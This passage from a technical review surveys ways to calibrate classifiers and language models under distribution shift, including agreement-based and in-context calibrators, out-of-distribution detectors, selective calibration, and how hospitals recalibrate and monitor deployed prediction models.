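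BaseCal feeds the post-trained model's answer into the base model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. This assumes that the probability matches how often the post-trained model's answers are right. For Llama 3.1-8B, the ECE was 3.1% on TriviaQA but 24.6% and 29.6% on two other question sets.

A version of BaseCal that needs less compute is trained to reproduce the base model's internal activations. Tan and colleagues report that it did no worse on question sets it hadn't been trained on, whereas temperature scaling lost 8.9 points. But its average ECE over the four sets was about 20%, higher than the roughly 15% with transferred temperatures. Its ECE ranged from 3.9% on TriviaQA to 31.3% on SQuAD, so a method can transfer well and still be badly calibrated.

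The assumption failed for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested it on five Qwen3 models. When the base models scored whole responses, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 34% and 43%, worse than guessing. This is probably because base models rarely see such reasoning in training, so the responses are out of distribution for the reference model too.

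#### The model's judgement of its own answer

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "True", relative to the same probability for alternative answers. When this relative probability differs from the model's stated confidence, they make a small update to the model's weights that moves the stated confidence part of the way towards it. A detector starts these updates only when the model's uncertainty suggests that the questions have changed. Detection here determines when to recalibrate, but not by how much.

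The method, called SECL, reduced the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78% on 2,000 questions from four benchmarks. With the benchmarks in reverse order, the reductions were 16% to 60%. For some models, confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Phi 3.5-Mini's AUROC fell from 60.0% to 52.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

SECL works only if the true-or-false judgement is better calibrated than the stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues chose four models for which this was true. Checking this requires marked answers. It wasn't true for a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, and the method brought no improvement. They also tried agreement among ten answers as the training signal for Llama 3.2-3B. The ECE rose from 17.0% before training to 43.2%, because the model's answers often agreed when they were wrong.

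#### Agreement between answers

Zollo and colleagues got much better results from agreement. Their method, BASC, asks a model each calibration question twice and records whether the two answers match. It then fits a calibrator that predicts agreement from a single response. With enough questions, its confidence is guaranteed to match the rate of agreement, but the rate of right answers may be different. At a given confidence $c$,

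$$|P(\text{right}) - c| \le |P(\text{agree}) - c| + |P(\text{right}) - P(\text{agree})|.$$

Adding unlabelled questions shrinks only the first term on the right. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its agreement is 100% and its accuracy is 0%.

Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the average ECE was 19.7% for token probabilities, 8.3% for BASC, and 5.1% for a calibrator fitted on correctness labels. The next table shows the results when the calibration and test questions differed. Its last column is the agreement among 100 fresh answers to each test question.

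| Shift | Token probabilities | BASC | Agreement on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in other languages | 13.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Another set of maths problems | 10.1% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Another set of factual questions | 29.0% | 15.7% | 14.1% |

Asking the model the target questions repeatedly largely solved the problem for maths, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. On factual questions, even 100 answers left an ECE of 14.1%. A simpler version of BASC, which only recalibrates token probabilities, made calibration worse on the second kind of shift, with an ECE of 14.0%. These results don't contradict the one for Llama 3.2-3B, since the models and questions were different, but together they mean a developer has to check agreement against marked answers before relying on it.

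### Labelled examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few labelled examples of the target task in the prompt to show the model what to do, and these can also serve as calibration data. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) have the model predict each example's label before it reads the answer, and record its confidence and whether it was right. A small network called CalibFormer turns this record into a confidence for the new input. They trained it on three other language models and ten other tasks.

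On eight new tasks, CalibFormer reduced Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 25.7% to 7.2%. Fitting a temperature on the examples in the prompt reduced it to 9.1%, so the labels account for most of the gain. On four tasks with five to eight examples, CalibFormer reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE from 12.2% to 4.5%.

Dhar and colleagues also varied the information that the network receives. Its ECE was 5.47% when it received only the confidences and the record of right and wrong predictions on the target, almost the same as the full version's 5.41%. Adding a numerical description of each text raised the ECE to 8.46%, because the network learned associations with particular subjects that didn't carry over. The method covers only classification, and the examples in the prompt came from the same dataset as the test inputs.

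### Does learning to abstain also calibrate a model?

Unanswerable questions have the same appeal as outlier images. A collection of them never goes out of date, because no model can answer them. Training on them can teach a model to decline the Napoleon question, but it is much less clear that this would correct the model's confidence about chemistry. None of the language-model studies above reports testing this directly, by training a model on unanswerable questions and then measuring its ECE on answerable ones from an unfamiliar subject.

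There is good reason to doubt that abstention training would reliably calibrate a model's confidence on answerable questions. Suppose two models both decline every unanswerable question and both answer chemistry questions with a confidence of 0.8, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Because they behave identically on the unanswerable questions, that data gives no evidence that only the second model needs correcting. Abstention training might still lower confidence in general, as adding textures does for image classifiers, but that would improve the second model's calibration and worsen the first's.

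Zollo and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training tends to make reasoning models overconfident and poor at abstaining. One remedy might help with both faults if they have a common cause, but they could also be separate effects of the same training.

Some abstention training does use evidence of correctness. Hedna and colleagues mention TruthRL, which rewards a model for abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer when it is uncertain. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward for answering is $2p - 1$, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is above 0.5. To learn this, it needs feedback on whether its own answers are right, including answers on unfamiliar subjects if it is to abstain correctly there. That feedback teaches it only whether $p$ is above 0.5, so it could make every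 decision correctly and still state a confidence of 0.99 whenever it answers.

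## What should be collected and checked before a calibrator is deployed?

A developer should collect labelled target inputs first, because only these can show that a calibrator works on the inputs it will receive once deployed. A thorough check can take thousands of labels, so most projects also need data that is easier to collect.

| Data | Use for detection | Use for calibration | What it cannot show |
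|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ID examples | Set the threshold, and so the false alarm rate | Fit a calibrator for ID inputs | How many outliers the detector catches; accuracy after a shift |
| Corrupted ID examples | Check whether the detector rejects damaged inputs that the classifier gets right | Fit a calibrator for inputs of similar difficulty | Whether real shifts cause errors at the same confidence levels |
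| Labelled examples from other domains | Measure how often the detector rejects known classes at a new site | Fit and test calibrators across sites | Accuracy at a site unlike all of them |
| Unrelated outliers | Train a detector, and test it on other kinds of outlier | Lower a single model's confidence (often at a cost on ID inputs); usually unhelpful for ensembles | How far accuracy falls on shifted inputs from the known classes |
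| Unlabelled target inputs | Reveal a change in the inputs; supply candidate outliers | Estimate class frequencies under label shift, or weights under covariate shift | Whether predictions are right; which kind of shift has occurred |
| Labelled target inputs | Measure missed outliers and false alarms in use | Fit and test the calibrator | Behaviour on cases too rare to appear in the sample; accuracy after the next shift |

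Labelers should record each target input's true class, or note that it belongs to none of the classes, so that the labels stay useful after the classifier changes.

### Hold out whole hospitals, cameras or periods

If a developer shuffles images from several hospitals and splits them at random, every hospital appears in both the calibration set and the test set. The test then measures calibration at hospitals already used to fit the calibrator, which is weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be at a new one.

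*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from five models that predict chronic kidney disease. After isotonic recalibration, ECE was 0.000 on internal test data. On patients from another source, every model's ECE exceeded 0.68, and AUROC fell from 100% to between 48% and 58%. The result shows that an internal test can miss large errors, but it doesn't estimate their size at a typical hospital, because seven of the models' 24 input features were missing for the external patients.

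A better test leaves out one hospital at a time. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, did this with four sites. For each site, the researchers trained a model on the other three, fitted a calibrator on held-out patients from those three, and applied both to the site left out. It matters that they retrained the model as well as refitting the calibrator, because a model trained on a hospital's patients has already adapted to them.

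The developer should report the error for each hospital separately. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that pooling hospitals gives the largest ones the most weight and lets opposite errors cancel. The number of hospitals tested also limits what the results can show about a new one. If a new hospital is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that its error is worse than any seen so far is about one in five after four hospitals and one in 21 after twenty.

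The held-out group should differ from the rest of the data in the way the developer expects future inputs to differ. To prepare for a new scanner, the developer would leave out all the images from one scanner. To prepare for changes over time, they would fit on earlier periods and test on a later one, and to prepare for new dog breeds, they would leave out whole breeds.

Artificial shifts used for testing should also differ from those used for fitting. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) fitted their method on some kinds of image alteration and tested it on others. A developer who fits a calibrator with texture images as outliers should test it on another kind of outlier from a different collection.

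The choice of outliers can greatly change a threshold. In the two-threshold test by Li and colleagues, the best confidence threshold was 0.927 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers but 0.371 with handwritten digits, so using 0.927 when the outliers were digits would have rejected many correct predictions unnecessarily.

Each step that uses labels also needs its own examples. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides CIFAR-10 into six parts: 45,000 images to train the classifier, 2,000 to choose when to stop training, 1,000 to measure typical features, 1,000 to fit combinations of scores, 1,000 to choose thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test. This prevents a method from being tested on examples it has already used. But all six parts come from the same distribution, so the split provides no evidence about shifted inputs.

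### Fit the calibrator on inputs that pass the detector

In a common design, a detector in front of the classifier rejects unfamiliar inputs, perhaps sending them to a person, and the calibrator provides a confidence for the rest. Rejection changes how often the classifier is right at a given raw confidence among the remaining inputs, so the developer has to fit the calibrator on inputs that pass the detector.

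Suppose a two-class classifier has the same gap between its logits on every photograph. A developer labels 1,000 random target photographs, of which 800 are like the training data and 200 come from an unfamiliar camera. An out-of-distribution detector rejects 50 of the familiar photographs and 150 of the unfamiliar ones. Within each group, it is equally likely to reject right and wrong predictions.

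| Photographs | Number | Classified correctly | Accepted by the detector | Accepted and classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 720 (90%) | 750 | 675 (90%) |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 | 695 (86.9%) |

A temperature fitted on the 800 accepted photographs gives the right confidence for them, 0.869. A temperature fitted on all 1,000 photographs gives 0.80, which is about 7 points too low. One fitted on held-out familiar photographs gives 0.90, which is about 3 points too high, because the accepted photographs include some unfamiliar ones.

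The calibrator needs refitting if the developer later changes the detector's threshold. The labelled sample should also include any giraffes that pass the detector, counted as wrong predictions. Ten such giraffes would lower accuracy among accepted inputs to 85.8%.

Fisch and colleagues call the goal selective calibration. Among accepted inputs, predictions made with confidence $p$ should be right with probability $p$:

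$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{accepted}) = p.$$

Their method leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged and trains a selector to reject inputs on which that confidence is unreliable. An ordinary selector instead rejects inputs on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. It might reject a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer because the outcome is uncertain, but a doctor can still use an accurate estimate of 30%, and a selector trained for calibration can keep it.

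The selector could reach low calibration error by rejecting almost everything, so Fisch and colleagues set a minimum share of inputs that it must accept. Their selector's calibration error, summarized across acceptance rates, was 18% to 25% lower than that of simpler selectors, such as those based on confidence.

Rejecting some inputs can't correct confidences that are too high on every input, so *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) fits the selector and a calibrator together. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes selective calibration because training its networks on outliers to improve detection can worsen calibration on in-distribution inputs. Its selector rejects the inputs on which confidence and accuracy probably differ most.

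### A single score for classifying and rejecting

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) criticises the usual design, which it calls reject-or-classify, where a detector screens inputs before the classifier's prediction is used. The design rejects inputs based only on how unfamiliar they are, so it can reject an image of a dog that the classifier would recognise easily. It also treats every rejection as certain, even though developers commonly set the threshold to reject 5% of in-distribution inputs. Finally, it cannot correct a detector score that grows too slowly as inputs become less familiar.

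Their alternative adds an "unfamiliar" class to the softmax, using only held-out ID data:

1. Compute the detector's score for each held-out ID example.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a non-linear function that turns the score into an extra logit, by minimising the negative log-likelihood of these labels.
4. For a new input, apply the softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together.

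Suppose a photograph has the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. If its extra logit is 0, the probability of cat is 0.61 and that of "unfamiliar" is 0.08. If the extra logit is 3, those probabilities are 0.24 and 0.64, so the system rejects the photograph, but not with certainty. A photograph with the same detector score but much larger logits for cat, dog and horse could be accepted.

The next table gives ECEs for classifiers trained on ImageNet, with two detector scores. Rejection counts as correct only for outliers.

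| Test images | Largest logit: reject-or-classify | Largest logit: combined | Nearest neighbours: reject-or-classify | Nearest neighbours: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 6.2% | 5.6% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 48.0% | 47.6% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 56.3% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| Outliers similar to ImageNet (NINCO) | 40.3% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 31.0% |
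| Wildlife outliers (iNaturalist) | 22.6% | 17.3% | 19.6% | 14.6% |

Combining the scores helped with semantic outliers, but little or not at all under covariate shift. This fits the data that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used, because the relabelled examples are unusual in-distribution photographs, which don't show how often the classifier is right about corrupted ones. The examples also aren't real outliers, so a probability of 0.64 for "unfamiliar" need not mean that 64% of the inputs given that probability after deployment are outliers.

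### A better detector can let through more mistakes

A system that can reject inputs has to handle both outliers and in-distribution (ID) inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied the two together in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. In their setting, rejecting an ID input that the classifier would have got wrong doesn't count as an error, as it would in an ordinary detection test.

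The networks had 50 layers and were trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Each threshold was set to accept 95% of the correct predictions. The table shows the share of bad inputs that also passed, and the figure for outliers is an average over nine datasets.

| Score | Wrong ID predictions accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| SIRC, using entropy and features | 54.0% | 30.1% |

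The energy score accepted fewer outliers than plain confidence did, but more of the ID photographs that the network misclassified. The network misclassified 19% of ID photographs. In a stream of 1,000 ID photographs and 100 outliers, plain confidence would therefore accept about 142 outliers and misclassified photographs combined, and the energy score would accept about 168. If accepting an outlier and accepting a misclassified photograph are equally harmful, the energy score is better only with more than about 420 outliers per 1,000 ID photographs.

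SIRC is Xia and Bouganis's own method, and would accept about 133 bad inputs in the same stream. It combines an ordinary confidence score with a score $s$ for how familiar the input's internal features are. With plain confidence, the rejection score is

$$(1 - \text{confidence})\left(1 + e^{-(s - \mu + 3\sigma)/\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ on ID data. For a typical ID input, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on confidence. Five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. An input that unfamiliar with a confidence of 0.95 ranks level with a typical input whose confidence is 0.60.

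A developer can set up SIRC with ID data alone, but it only ranks inputs, so the accepted ones still need a calibrator. Adding a feature score can also make error detection worse. When Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine confidence and entropy with a simple feature distance, the AUROC for finding errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.4% to 88.1%.

Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.1% of those predictions were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the score that included distance could meet the guarantee.

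Comparing many thresholds increases the number of labelled examples needed for such a guarantee. For one threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted examples without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted inputs is at most 5%. Gogulapati's correction for comparing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size raises that number to 171. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

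### How hospitals recalibrate models in use

Clinical researchers have followed deployed prediction models for years, and they often learn what eventually happened to each patient. Their models usually predict the probability of an event, such as death, so a model is calibrated when the event occurs as often as predicted.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) studied a model in use at five New York hospitals. The researchers recalibrated it on 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, far more than are needed to fit the two parameters of Platt scaling, and tested it on 17,278 patients from the first nine months of 2023. The model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 81%, but its average calibration error before recalibration was 19 percentage points. Changing only the intercept reduced the error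 to 4 points, and Platt scaling reduced it to 1 point.

The overestimation was worse for women than for men, which an overall figure would have hidden. Platt scaling largely corrected it for both.

However, after recalibration the model flagged 35% of malnourished patients, down from 75%. Among the 4,005 malnourished patients in the test group, that would mean about 1,600 more missed cases. Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked, so lowering the threshold to match would flag the same patients as before. A developer who installs a new calibrator therefore has to review every threshold that uses its output.

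Sometimes a new site knows how common an outcome is but has no labelled predictions. *ARMD-Predict* then shifts the model's probabilities by the difference in outcome rates:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{local}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{model}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}) + \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}}).$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and $\pi$ is the share of infections that are resistant. If that share is 25% in the training data and 10% locally, a prediction of 30% becomes 12.5%. The formula is exact only under label shift, so the adjusted predictions need checking against a sample of local outcomes.

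#### How often to update

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compares schedules for updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The data cover 24 quarters, with an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths in each. The scores below are Brier scores for a single outcome, so lower is better.

| Update | Numbers estimated each time | Updated every quarter | Updated every two years |
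|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Recalibrating every two years helped, and recalibrating quarterly helped only slightly more. Refitting the whole model every quarter did not improve the Brier score, probably because 60 deaths are too few to estimate 15 numbers. All the differences are small. Giving every patient the average risk for the whole period, 13.2%, would have scored 0.115, which is better than never updating the model.

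The quarterly schedule was also unrealistically fast. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's outcomes and tested it on the next quarter's patients, but a hospital would have to wait a year to learn those outcomes.

Other models are updated when a problem is detected. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and updated themselves when the error passed a limit. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling for intensive care on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions, then checking calibration every quarter. The United States Veterans Affairs system recalibrates its hospital mortality model every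 year, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

No single interval between checks suits every model. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that routine updating could add variability, and they recommend the simplest update that corrects the observed error. Known changes should prompt a check whatever the schedule. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises assessing the effect of any new scanner, stain or software, and finding the cause of a problem before retraining.

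### What a developer can monitor without labels

Labels often arrive late, but a team can immediately measure how far the inputs have changed, the classifier's average confidence, and the share of inputs that the detector rejects. Suppose the detector normally rejects 5% of inputs. In a batch of 1,000, chance alone would rarely push that share above about 6.5%, so a rate of 12% is strong evidence that the inputs have changed.

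None of these measurements can establish that the classifier is still calibrated. As Fisch and colleagues note, a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. The rejection rate may rise because of a new camera whose images the classifier handles well, or stay at 5% while the classifier makes more mistakes on new subtypes.

Predictions can be misleading when they aren't checked against outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports the results of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so someone who monitored only the predictions would have concluded that more patients were dying.

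An alarm from any of the three measurements is a good reason to label a random sample of recent inputs. The developer should also label some when there is no alarm. If the classifier is right about 90% of the time, labeling 100 random accepted inputs a month is enough to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of 3 points. Combining a year of these samples reduces the standard error to 0.9 points.

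The sample has to include accepted inputs. Otherwise, a detector-first system produces labels mainly for the inputs it rejects, because people examine those. Those labels can show how many rejections were unnecessary, but they provide no evidence about the predictions that users received.
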